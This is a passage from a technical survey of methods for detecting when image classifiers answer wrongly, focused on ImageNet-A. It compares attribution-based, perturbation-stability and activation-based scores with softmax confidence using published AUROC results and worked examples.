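A comparison from November 2025 found that scores computed from the class probabilities did best on ordinary errors. When the test images differed more strongly from the training data, geometric scores, which use distances or directions among activations, did best on convolutional networks. The results for MACS and the Mahalanobis detector fit this pattern fairly well, although attacked images are a separate case.

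It is unclear which side of this divide ImageNet-A falls on. Its photographs show familiar classes, but they come from outside ImageNet and were kept only if two networks misclassified them. None of the six papers that introduced the scores above includes a test on ImageNet-A, so we can't tell from their results.

### Does a wrong answer leave unusual activations?

All of these scores assume to some extent that the network's activations differ between wrong answers and right ones. The scores that compare an image with its predicted class also need a misclassified image to match that class poorly. Papernot and McDaniel argued that it should. They reasoned that an image starts out in its correct class, so if the network gets it wrong, some layer must have moved it to the wrong class. Comparing the layers should then reveal the change.

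The argument works well for attacked images. The network classified the original picture correctly, and the added perturbation is too small to change the early activations much. The first layers therefore still indicate the original class, while the last layers indicate a different one. Scores based on neighbours, votes or classification maps can all detect this mismatch.

It is much weaker for an ordinary photograph that the network gets wrong. The photograph belongs to its correct class because of what it shows, and its colours, edges and textures may not resemble those of other members of the class. Lehmann and Ebner point out that early layers respond to simple features that many classes share, so images of different classes lie close together in those layers. A photograph might be closer to the wrong class in every layer, and the layers would then agree on the wrong answer.

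Papernot and McDaniel examined a case that shows how this could happen. A residual network trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". They retrieved the ten basketball images in the training set whose activations in the last hidden layer were closest to the photograph's. All ten showed basketball players, and the ball was often in the air near the top of the picture and similar in colour to the football. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the closest images from that class showed tennis players in white on a green background. The example shows that an unaltered photograph can share real visual features with the class the network wrongly assigns to it, but it doesn't prove that basketball images were the closest overall, because they searched only within the predicted class.

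If such features produce both the high MSP and the activations typical of the wrong class, checking the activations adds little. DkNN would find many neighbours with the predicted label, most layers in SelfChecker++ would infer the same class, and the photograph's MACS map would be close to the proto-map. ConfidNet doesn't compare the image with a class directly, but it learns from mistakes on training images, which may have little in common with photographs selected because networks fail on them. A correctly classified photograph with an odd viewpoint or background can also have unusual activations, and would then score lower than an error whose activations look normal.

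## Scores built from attributions and from the stability of a prediction

Most activation scores need stored training data or an additional network trained on examples of success and failure. Another group of scores often needs only the classifier and the image. Some start from attributions, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. Others change the image slightly and check whether the label stays the same. Nearly all of the scores in this group assume that a small change is more likely to overturn a wrong label than a right one.

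### How to compute an attribution

The simplest attribution is a gradient, which measures how much the logit of the predicted class would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. It can miss important pixels. Suppose a logit rises from 0 to 5 as a pixel goes from black (0) to mid-grey (0.5), then stays at 5 as the pixel goes to white (1). If the pixel is white, the gradient is 0, even though turning the pixel black would lower the logit from 5 to 0.

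Integrated gradients, a widely used method, avoids this by following the image all the way from a baseline, usually a black picture. If $x$ is the image, $x^b$ the baseline and $F$ the logit of the predicted class, the attribution of pixel $j$ is

$$A_j(x) = (x_j - x^b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\big(x^b + \alpha(x - x^b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the picture brightens from the baseline to the full image. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is how much the pixel's value changes. In the example, the gradient is 10 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 5 and the attribution is 5 × 1 = 5. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points.

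Integrated gradients has a useful property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for the baseline:

$$\sum_j A_j(x) = F(x) - F(x^b)$$

An attribution map is not yet a confidence score, because it has one number per pixel and ranking predictions requires one number per prediction. Adding up the attributions provides no new information, since by completeness the sum is the logit minus a constant for the black image, and the logit was already available. A neat map is also not evidence that the prediction is correct. If a network calls a dragonfly a manhole cover, integrated gradients distributes the "manhole cover" logit over the pixels just as it would distribute the logit of a correct label. Whether people can spot mistakes by looking at such maps is a separate question.

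### Attribution-based confidence

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) uses attributions to choose which pixels to change when testing a prediction. The test changes the image slightly many times and counts how often the label stays the same. Random changes work badly because most of a photograph's tens of thousands of pixels barely affect the label, so the label would stay the same close to 100% of the time for nearly every image. Attributions are concentrated on a small share of the pixels, and changing those gives a much harder test.

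Their score, attribution-based confidence or ABC, takes five steps:

1. Compute the attribution $A_j$ of every pixel for the predicted class.
2. Turn the attributions into sampling probabilities:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

3. Make $S$ copies of the image. In each one, choose pixels according to these probabilities and set them to the baseline value.
4. Classify the copies.
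5. Report the share of copies that keep the original label.

Dividing by $x_j$ corrects for brightness. With a black baseline, a bright pixel gets a large attribution partly because it is far from black. Dividing by the pixel's value leaves the average gradient along the path. Jha and colleagues show that this ratio approximates the logit's sensitivity to the pixel if the attribution grows roughly in proportion to the pixel's value.

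In a small example with invented numbers, an image has four pixels. The predicted class has a logit of 4 for this image and 0 for a black picture, and the runner-up class's logit is always 2. Each copy of the image has one blackened pixel, which subtracts that pixel's attribution from the predicted class's logit.

| Pixel | Value | Attribution | Size of ratio | Probability | Top logit without it | Label |
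|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Changes |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | Stays |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | Stays |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | Stays |

About 60 of every 100 copies have pixel 1 blackened and change their label, so the ABC score is about 0.4. If the four pixels had equal chances of being blackened, 75 of every 100 copies would keep the label. Jha and colleagues call ABC a conservative estimate because of this difference. Because ABC ignores the sign of an attribution, it also blackens pixel 2 in a fifth of the copies, even though pixel 2 counts against the predicted class and blackening it only strengthens the label.

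The published algorithm doesn't specify how many pixels to change per copy. The probabilities add up to 1, so changing each pixel independently with its own probability would alter one pixel per copy on average, which would rarely change the label of a large photograph. In an illustration, Jha and colleagues instead mask the pixels with the top 0.2% and the top 4% of attributions, or about 100 and 2,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. The number of pixels affects the score, because masking more of the important ones tends to change the label more often.

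### What the ABC experiments measured

Jha and colleagues first tested ABC on handwritten digits from MNIST that had been rotated or placed on a new background. As the rotation angle grew from 0 to 50 degrees, the network's accuracy and its ABC scores fell. They then gave the digit network images from two other datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and notMNIST (letters). ABC was above 0.85 for 70% of the ordinary digits, 26% of the letters and 19% of the clothing.

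A threshold of 0.85 would therefore reject 81% of the clothing, but also 30% of the digits, even though a good digit classifier gets nearly all digits right. If we pair a random digit with a random clothing image, the digit certainly scores higher when it is above 0.85 and the clothing is not, which happens in 0.70 × 0.81 = 57% of pairs. The digit certainly scores lower when the reverse is true, which happens in 0.30 × 0.19 = 6% of pairs. The AUROC for telling digits from clothing must then lie between 0.57 and 0.94, a range too wide to rank ABC against other scores.

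Jha and colleagues attacked MNIST images with FGSM and PGD, and ImageNet images with those two plus DeepFool and CW. They also tried adversarial patches, conspicuous stickers designed to force a chosen label. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they placed banana and toaster patches with a size setting of 25%, and a 50-by-50-pixel baseball patch made with a method called LaVAN. Most of the patched images got low ABC scores. In their example, a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, keeps its label when its most important pixels are removed. With the banana patch added, the network labels the photograph "banana", but it labels many of the altered copies "yawl" again.

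For attacks and patches, the paper plots the share of images below each confidence level but gives no AUROC or comparison with MSP. It compares ABC with only one other score, a calibration model trained on held-out images, using digits rotated by 50 degrees. On the images of clothing and letters, computing the attributions with integrated gradients worked better than with plain gradients, and DeepSHAP, which is based on a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff, worked slightly better still.

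For ImageNet-A, the most important gap is that these experiments compare one set of images with another, not right answers with wrong ones within an ordinary test set. They therefore don't show whether ABC detects errors or mainly unfamiliar and tampered pictures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems (2021)*, a guide to arguing that a machine is safe enough to use, treats ABC as one possible check while the machine is running. It adds that users would have to justify assuming that the attributions are accurate, and that a system would probably also need a separate guard against unsuitable surroundings.

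### Introspective learning

Gradients can also measure how much the *network* would have to change to give a different answer. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Introspective Learning*, used this as the input to a second network. If the classifier calls a bird a spoonbill, they consider every other class in turn: why a spoonbill rather than a flamingo, or a crane? For each alternative class $I$, they pretend that $I$ is the correct label and compute the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, with respect to the weights $W_L$ of the final layer:

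$$r_I = \nabla_{W_L} J(y_I, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the network's output and $y_I$ is the pretended label. A large gradient means that training on that label would change the weights a lot.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the final-layer weights of class $k$ is $(p_k - 1)\,h$ when $k$ is the pretended class and $p_k\,h$ otherwise, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $h$ is the vector of activations just before the final layer. Suppose a network is almost certain that a digit is a 5 and the pretended label is 0. The weights for "5" get a gradient close to $h$, those for "0" get one close to $-h$, and the rest get gradients close to zero. Prabhushankar and AlRegib observed this pattern in a trained digit network. They also show that, under an approximation, one backward pass with all the classes marked at once can replace a separate pass for each class.

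The formula implies that the second network receives only $h$ and the probabilities, which the classifier had already computed. The gradients rearrange this information, perhaps into a form that is easier to learn from. ConfidNet also starts from the activations before the final layer, but it estimates whether an answer is right, while the introspective network gives a new answer with its own softmax probabilities.

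On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, adding the second network made almost no difference. It changed the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 91.02% to 90.93%. The average calibration error of the four networks tested was 0.04 with and without it. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of predictions, grouped by confidence.

The gains appeared on distorted pictures. CIFAR-10-C contains 950,000 versions of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, with 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. On these pictures, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 71.4%. Gains were larger for blur than for changes in brightness or contrast. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this difference to using only the last layer. Calibration also improved on average, both on these pictures and on CIFAR-10-CURE, another distorted set. For a network already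 trained to cope with distortion, accuracy rose only from 89.85% to 89.89%, but the calibration error fell by 43%.

They also compared how well MSP from the two networks separated CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures in other datasets. With the second network, the AUROC rose from 88.6% to 97.8% on textures, from 89.4% to 91.2% on house numbers and from 89.4% to 91.3% on photographs of places. It fell slightly on the LSUN scene dataset, from 96.1% to 95.7%. These tests measure unknown-class detection, so neither they nor the calibration results show how well the second network ranks right answers above wrong ones.

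The method would also be hard to run on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradients are 640 numbers per image. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 final activations and 1,000 classes, they would be about two million, and a first layer of 300 units, as in the CIFAR-10 version, would need over 600 million weights. Prabhushankar and AlRegib acknowledge that the approach becomes prohibitive with many classes. They also warn that the second network can reinforce any bias in the first, because all of its evidence comes from the first. If the first network had learned to associate a background with the wrong class, it would pass that association on to the second.

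### Comparing an image with its mirror image

In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) test the stability of a prediction without computing attributions. They change the whole image in a way that shouldn't affect what it shows, such as flipping it from left to right or zooming in by 5%, and compare the network's probabilities before and after. Their "natural errors" are ordinary errors in the sense used here, not natural adversarial images.

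The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. If $F_c(x)$ is the probability of class $c$ for image $x$ and $t(x)$ is the changed image, then

$$D_{KL} = \sum_c F_c(x)\,\log\frac{F_c(x)}{F_c(t(x))}$$

A high divergence is evidence against the prediction. In a made-up example with two classes, a change in the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2) gives a divergence of 0.04, and a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.7) gives 0.79. A threshold between these two values would accept the first prediction and reject the second.

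On ImageNet photographs altered by the CW attack, the divergence between an image and its mirror image had a near-perfect AUROC. The choice of transformation made little difference. In a harder test, where the attacker could settle for any wrong class, flipping reached 96.6%, zooming 96.4% and changing the brightness curve 94.1%. The advantage over MSP grew with the confidence of the attack. On CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC fell to about 50% or lower as the attacker pushed the wrong class further ahead, while the divergence still detected the altered images.

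Ordinary errors were much harder to catch. To detect them, Bahat and colleagues added a small network that takes the highest logits for the original image and five transformed versions, and learns to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong. The table gives AUROCs. STL-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and "adversarial" marks classifiers whose training included attacked images.

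| Test set | MSP | Divergence | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 80.6% | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| STL-10, adversarial | 81.3% | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 84.2% | 82.5% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 85.2% | 87.5% |

The divergence was at most one point better than MSP, and it was worse on both adversarially trained classifiers. The small network was better than MSP in every case, by about three to six points. Part of that gain may not come from stability, because the network also receives the original logits and is trained on labelled mistakes. Aigrain and Detyniecki also improved on MSP in some tests, using the logits alone. Separating the two effects would require a version trained only on the original logits, which Bahat and colleagues do not report.

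### Two out of Three

*Two out of Three (ToT)* (Lee and Vijayan, 2025) changes the picture more drastically, by cropping it to the object that the network predicts. If the network labels a photograph "golden retriever", a separate model that finds objects from a written description searches the photograph for a "dog". ToT makes three crops of each region this model finds, one fitting the region exactly, one with 5 extra pixels on every side, and one with 10. The original network then classifies each crop. If none gets the original label, ToT treats the original prediction as doubtful.

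The third source of predictions is the network's activations just before the final layer. Lee and Vijayan divide them into a three-by-three grid and assign each position to one of 1,000 clusters built from 200 training images per class. A table records how often each cluster occurred with each class, and averaging over the nine positions gives the two most likely classes. When the original prediction is doubtful, ToT returns one of these two classes if it matches the original prediction or a prediction from a crop, and otherwise returns no prediction.

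Lee and Vijayan tested ToT on two subsets of ImageNet, with 78 and 64 classes, using four convolutional networks and a vision transformer. On ordinary images, the comparison with unblurred crops rejected about 6% of the predictions, and the rest were more accurate than the full set. On images attacked with PGD or AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, unblurred crops were not enough, because they often produced the same wrong label as the full image. With moderately blurred crops, the second prediction differed from the original on more than 80% of the attacked images. With a somewhat stronger blur, the answers that ToT did give were right 60% to 90% of the time.

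They did not test ToT on natural adversarial images. Blurring may help less on those, because it works by weakening a computed pattern, which these images lack. ToT has an advantage over most of the other scores because it finds objects with a separate model, which may recognise things that the classifier gets wrong. To the extent that ToT succeeds because of that model, its success would not show that the classifier's own values reveal its errors. ToT also returns a decision rather than a score, so comparing it with MSP would require matching the share of images that each rejects.

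### Are wrong answers fragile?

Flipping, zooming or blurring an attacked image often changes the network's prediction, which can reveal that the original answer was wrong. The most likely reason is that an attack adjusts each pixel for its exact position, so these transformations disturb the attack's pattern but leave the object visible. But this fragility depends on what the attacker optimised. When Bahat and colleagues let the attacker take their detector into account, the wrong answers became stable under flipping. At a threshold that rejects 1% of correct answers, the share of attacked images that evaded the mirror-image test rose from 2% to 100%. Adjusting the detector's softmax temperature reduced that share to 53% and forced the attacker to make changes that people could see.

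Ordinary errors are fragile too, on average. *RAT* measures fragility by the robust radius, the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

$$\text{RR}(x) = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)$$

The size of a change $\delta$ is the largest change to any one pixel value. For a ResNet-18, the median radius was 8.91 × 10⁻⁴ for correct answers and 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ for wrong ones. Although the medians differ more than fivefold, the two groups overlap, so the correct answer had the larger radius in only 83% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer (the AUROC). Training on attacked images nearly quadrupled the median radius of correct answers and tripled that of wrong ones, but left the AUROC almost unchanged at 82.5%.

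A fragile prediction often has a low MSP as well, since both can result from two classes being nearly tied, so the test is whether fragility ranks predictions better than MSP. With *RAT*'s training method, the radius did better than MSP on a CIFAR-10 network (AUROC 95.9% against 93.7%). On an ImageNet ResNet-50 it did worse (84.7% against 86.8%). In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that a consistency score was worse than MSP on ordinary errors and better on attacked images. They also found many stable wrong predictions on retinal scans.

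*On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) compared 150 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones also gave more stable and confident answers when the pictures were rotated or turned grey, on ImageNet-A as well as on easier sets. Because this compares networks with each other, it doesn't support the assumption that a single network's unstable answers are the wrong ones. For example, one network could be right on 40% of the images and stable on 50%, while another is right on 80% and stable on 90%. The second network is more accurate and more stable, but all of its errors could be among its stable answers.

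Natural adversarial images may well include stable errors. For example, a network might label a photograph of a small lizard on a wide beach "seashore". A flip, a slight zoom or a mild blur would leave the sand and water visible, so the label would probably stay the same. This is an inference, because none of the experiments above tests how the scores behave on such photographs.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled (2024)*, a paper on finding tampered training images, gives it some indirect support. In one untampered CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, multiplying the pixel values made the cat vanish, but the network's prediction stayed the same because it relied on a pattern that remained. A stable label can therefore depend on something other than the object, although the prediction in this example was correct.

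ABC could have the same problem. Jha and colleagues observed that wrong answers on unfamiliar and attacked images often depend on a small group of pixels with high attributions, which makes them easy to overturn. Background evidence may be spread over many more pixels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wrong label "seashore" has a logit of 10, made up of 0.01 from each of 1,000 background pixels, and "lizard" has a fixed logit of 6. Blackening 100 of those pixels in each copy would lower the top logit only to 9, so every copy would keep the wrong label and ABC would be 1.

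Cropping, as in ToT, should be more effective because it can remove the background altogether. However, ToT searches for the class the network predicted, not the main object. If that class is "seashore", the search may return the beach, and the crops would confirm the mistake. If the network predicted "manhole cover" for a dragonfly on a plain leaf, the search might find nothing to crop, and ToT would correctly treat the prediction as doubtful.

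## Tests on natural adversarial images themselves

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) separates a ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-A from its correct answers on ordinary ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of about 0.91. But when the right and wrong answers both come from ImageNet-A, MSP can be little better than guessing, and one score that modifies the activations has fallen below chance. Scores that use activations have improved on MSP in both comparisons, but the gain in the one that uses both datasets comes from a detector trained on ImageNet-A itself.

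### Accuracy on ImageNet-A and what it does to the test

The accuracies in the table are from Hendrycks and colleagues, except the 61.0% for the network trained on Instagram pictures, which Orhan measured. The last column gives the standard error that an AUROC computed within ImageNet-A would have if the score carried no information.

| Network | Accuracy | Correct answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
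| ResNet-50 | 2.17% | 163 | 0.023 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 454 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-152 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 9.35% | 701 | 0.011 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 1,680 | 0.008 |
| DeiT-base (a vision transformer) | 28.2% | 2,115 | 0.007 |
| ResNeXt trained on Instagram pictures | 61.0% | 4,575 | 0.007 |

Squeeze-and-Excitation is an extra component that rescales each group of activations according to its average over the whole image. Adding it to a ResNeXt-101 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes, but by about ten points on ImageNet-A.

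Training against computed perturbations helped much less with these photographs, which contain none. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 from scratch on the 200 classes, partly on images attacked with FGSM or PGD. The PGD version did slightly better on ImageNet-A than the FGSM version, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 81.88%, against 89.22% for normal training. They also added training pictures with textures taken from paintings, so that the network would rely less on texture. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 1.31% to 2.09%.

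Higher accuracy makes error detection easier to measure. For the ResNet-50 in the table, an AUROC between about 0.455 and 0.545 could be due to chance. For the Instagram network, the range is only about 0.487 to 0.513.

Changing the network also changes which errors the detector has to find. Hendrycks and colleagues selected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost all of them are errors for that design. The Instagram network makes 2,925 errors, which may be harder or easier to detect than the ResNet-50's 7,337. If the more accurate network has a higher AUROC, its confidence may be more informative, or its errors may be easier to detect. Comparing two scores on the same network avoids this problem because both scores rank the same pairs.

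Shift detection also becomes a worse substitute for error detection as accuracy rises. Flagging every ImageNet-A image as an error would be correct for about 98% of the images with the ResNet-50, but only 39% with the Instagram network.

### Calibration and the rejection of low-confidence answers

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how far confidence was from accuracy on ImageNet-A with the root-mean-square calibration error:

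$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]}$$

Here $C$ is the MSP. The formula squares the gap between each confidence level and the share of correct answers at that level, averages the squares over the predictions and takes the square root. The result is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a network with an average MSP of 50% that gets 5% of the images right has a calibration error of at least 45%.

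Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues plot the calibration errors of several convolutional networks on ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, using charts that run from 30% to 65%. Errors that large mean the networks are badly miscalibrated on these images, but they don't show whether maximum softmax probability (MSP) tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

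Rejecting low-confidence answers tests the ranking more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the most confident answers of a ResNeXt-101, with and without Squeeze-and-Excitation, and plotted accuracy against the share kept. The chart's accuracy axis ends at 25%, so even among the most confident tenth of answers, at least three quarters were wrong.

A perfect score would do much better. The ResNeXt-101 without Squeeze-and-Excitation gets 5.85% of the images right. A perfect score would rank all of these in the top tenth, where accuracy would be 58.5%.

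The possible range of AURRA, the area under this curve, depends on the network's overall accuracy $a$. With an uninformative score, accuracy stays at $a$ however many answers the operator rejects, so the expected area is $a$. With a perfect score, accuracy is 1 until the correct answers run out, and after that it is $a/r$ when the operator keeps a share $r$. The area is then

$$\text{AURRA}_{\text{perfect}} = a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{r}\,dr = a(1-\ln a)$$

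For the ResNeXt-101 with 5.85% accuracy, ranking answers at random gives an AURRA of 5.85%, and ranking them perfectly by confidence gives 22.5%. An AURRA of 15% would be well above chance for this network but close to chance for one with 14% accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger networks and those with Squeeze-and-Excitation had better calibration and a higher AURRA, and described this as better error detection. These gains are not evidence that MSP became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because higher accuracy alone can produce both. A rise in accuracy from 5% to 10% doubles the AURRA of a random confidence score, and it also reduces calibration error if the network was overconfident and its confidence stays the same. An operator still benefits, because fewer of the accepted answers are wrong.

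### ImageNet-A errors against correct ImageNet answers

Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, compared an activation-based detector with MSP on ImageNet-A. PyTorch's standard ResNet-50, the network they used, classifies almost none of ImageNet-A correctly, so they took the correctly classified images from the ordinary ImageNet validation set.

Their detector is a linear support vector machine, or SVM, which learns one weight per input and places a boundary between two groups with as wide a margin as it can. Its inputs are the 2,048 activations $h(x)$ before the final layer and the 1,000 class probabilities $p(x)$, sorted from highest to lowest:

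$$g(x) = w \cdot [\,h(x),\ \text{sort}(p(x))\,] + b$$

The highest probability is the MSP, so the detector has all the baseline's information and much more. Gorbett and Blanchard trained it on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers with five-fold cross-validation. They split the images into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The table gives AUROCs, and they trained a separate SVM for each row.

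| Source of the wrong answers | MSP | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet errors | 0.853 | 0.898 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.656 | 0.897 |
| SUN, photographs of scenes | 0.830 | 0.983 |
| Places365, photographs of places | 0.846 | 0.983 |

MSP detected errors on ImageNet-A better than it detected ordinary errors. The correctly classified images in both rows are ordinary ImageNet photographs, so this ResNet-50's MSP must tend to be lower on ImageNet-A than on the ordinary photographs it gets wrong. The dragonfly that a ResNet-50 labelled a manhole cover with 99% confidence is therefore not typical. This fits the rule for selecting ImageNet-A images, which did not require a confident wrong answer.

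The SVM improved the AUROC on ImageNet-A by about three points, but the comparison favours the SVM. It was trained on thousands of ImageNet-A photographs and scored on others from the same set, while MSP had no such training. It could also have learned to recognise the source of the pictures instead of the errors. Gorbett and Blanchard wrongly describe ImageNet-A as a selection from ImageNet.

In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, they trained an SVM to distinguish kinds of failure, such as ordinary errors and errors on artificially corrupted pictures. The network had misclassified every image in that comparison, yet the SVM reached an AUROC of 1.0, while MSP reached 0.53. The activations clearly carry information about the kind of picture as well as about correctness.

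One test held the kind of picture roughly constant. Among corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the SVM separated those the network got right from those it got wrong with an AUROC of 0.956, compared with about 0.8 for MSP. This is better evidence that activations reveal errors. An equivalent test on ImageNet-A would need a network that classifies a reasonable number of the photographs correctly.

The advantage also depends on having examples of the failure in advance. Gorbett and Blanchard trained the CIFAR-10 detector on three kinds of failure and tested it on a fourth. On ordinary errors, its AUROC was 0.863 without training on them and 0.939 with it. MSP, which needs no examples, scored 0.930. On unseen FGSM images, the detector scored 0.822, just under MSP's 0.830. It still beat MSP on unseen house numbers, 0.987 to 0.954. They did not repeat this test with ImageNet-A as the unseen kind.

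A further CIFAR-10 experiment included only very confident answers, with an MSP above 0.99999. Within this group, MSP was almost useless (AUROC 0.513), but the SVM reached 0.922. The wrong answers included several kinds of failure, so the SVM's score again reflects both recognising errors and recognising unusual inputs. The experiment does show that two answers with nearly identical confidence can have clearly different activations.

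The column headings for the SVM on ImageNet appear to be swapped in the paper. The values above follow the order that matches the AUROC of 0.941 in its abstract. For ImageNet-A the order doesn't matter, because both columns contain 0.940.

The false alarm rates are a more serious problem. At the threshold that catches 95% of the ImageNet-O images, the SVM supposedly flags only 3.5% of the correct answers. Any ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 0.95 × 0.965 = 0.917, more than either AUROC printed for the SVM on that set, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. This makes it hard to trust the large improvement in the same column for ImageNet-A, where the false alarm rate falls from 42.3% with MSP to 5.2% with the SVM.

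Gorbett and Blanchard probably reversed the MSP score when they calculated the AUROC for PGD-attacked images in their ImageNet results. Those images had an average MSP of nearly 100%, while correct answers averaged 80%. If a high MSP is treated as a sign that an answer is correct, the AUROC should be close to 0, but the table lists 0.990, and none of the paper's ImageNet AUROCs is below 0.5. The ImageNet-A result doesn't have this problem, because the errors on ImageNet-A had a lower average MSP than the correct answers.

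### Right and wrong answers within ImageNet-A

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared MSP with 18 other scores and with their own method, CANARY. Within each set of images, they measured how well each score separated a network's correct answers from its mistakes. Distinguishing ImageNet-A photographs from other images therefore does not improve a score's result.

Their ImageNet-A results include these AUROCs:

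| Score | How it is computed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | Removes most of the smaller activations before computing the logits | 0.563 |
| MSP | Largest softmax probability | 0.554 |
| MaxLogit | Largest logit | 0.540 |
| Energy | Logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits | 0.517 |
| ReAct | Caps unusually large activations before computing the logits | 0.409 |

MSP's result is far below the 0.908 that Gorbett and Blanchard found. The networks may differ, but the change of task alone could produce such a gap. If a network's correct answers on ordinary photographs all had an MSP near 0.9, and its answers on ImageNet-A, right or wrong, were spread around 0.4, MSP would perfectly separate ImageNet-A errors from ordinary correct answers but would not help decide which ImageNet-A answers to trust.

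ReAct did worse than chance, scoring the wrong answer higher than the correct one in about 59 of every 100 pairs. A small sample probably doesn't explain this. Even if the network had only 55 correct answers, the standard error would be 0.04, and ReAct would be more than two standard errors below 0.5. MSP's 0.554 would be consistent with guessing in that case, but not if the network had 750 correct answers. ASH and MSP differ by less than one point, which is weak evidence about which is better.

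Reversing ReAct's scores would give an AUROC of 0.591, higher than MSP's. But always reversing them would work badly elsewhere, because ReAct averaged well above chance on a wider collection of images. These five values also shouldn't be taken as a result about convolutional networks in particular, since two of the study's five main networks are transformers.

The wider collection has 77 sets of images: 75 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings. The table gives average AUROCs over the 77 sets for some of the scores. ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

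| Score | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.854 |
| ReAct | 0.790 | 0.664 | 0.771 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, ignoring class | 0.525 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.807 | 0.776 | 0.423 |
| Trust Score | 0.836 | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| CANARY | 0.858 | 0.841 | 0.855 |

Every activation score in this table except CANARY did worse than MSP on all three networks, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.807 on one network and below chance on another. ImageNet-A makes up only 1/77 of each average, so a change of 0.1 in its AUROC would move the average by about 0.001. The averages therefore mainly show how well the scores work on artificial corruptions.

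CANARY is based on the idea that MSP reflects little of what the activations contain. A small change to the activations can raise or lower MSP only if it has a component along one particular direction, which differs from image to image. ViT-B/16 has 768 activations before its final layer, so there are 767 independent directions in which a small change barely affects MSP. This count doesn't show whether those directions contain information about errors, which Shin and Kim tested by experiment.

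The method works as follows:

1. Collect the activations of the training images that the network classified correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove those directions from a new image's activations. What remains is the residual.
3. Measure the distance from the residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance into $s_r$, the share of correct answers on a validation set that had a larger distance. Convert MSP into $s_m$, the share of those answers that had an MSP no higher than the new image's.
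5. Combine the two:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim chose the weight $w$ using ordinary validation images, so CANARY uses no examples from ImageNet-A before the test. The comparison with MSP is therefore much fairer than the comparison with the SVM.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the weight $w$ can change the ranking of two predictions. Prediction A has $s_m = 0.6$ and an unusual residual, with $s_r = 0.02$. Prediction B is less confident, with $s_m = 0.3$, but has a typical residual, with $s_r = 0.5$. At $w = 0.7$, the scores are −1.53 for A and −1.05 for B, so CANARY ranks B higher, although MSP ranks A higher. At $w = 0.95$, the scores are −0.68 for A and −1.18 for B, so CANARY ranks A higher, as MSP does. The best weights in the study ranged from 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4 to 0.95 for the networks whose MSP was already most reliable.

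On ImageNet-A, combining MSP with the distance to the predicted class improved the ranking on every network. Shin and Kim also tried the distance to all training images, regardless of class, but adding it made the ImageNet-A ranking worse on ViT-B/16. An image can be unusual compared with the whole training set and still be classified correctly, so it seems to matter whether it is unusual *for the class the network chose*.

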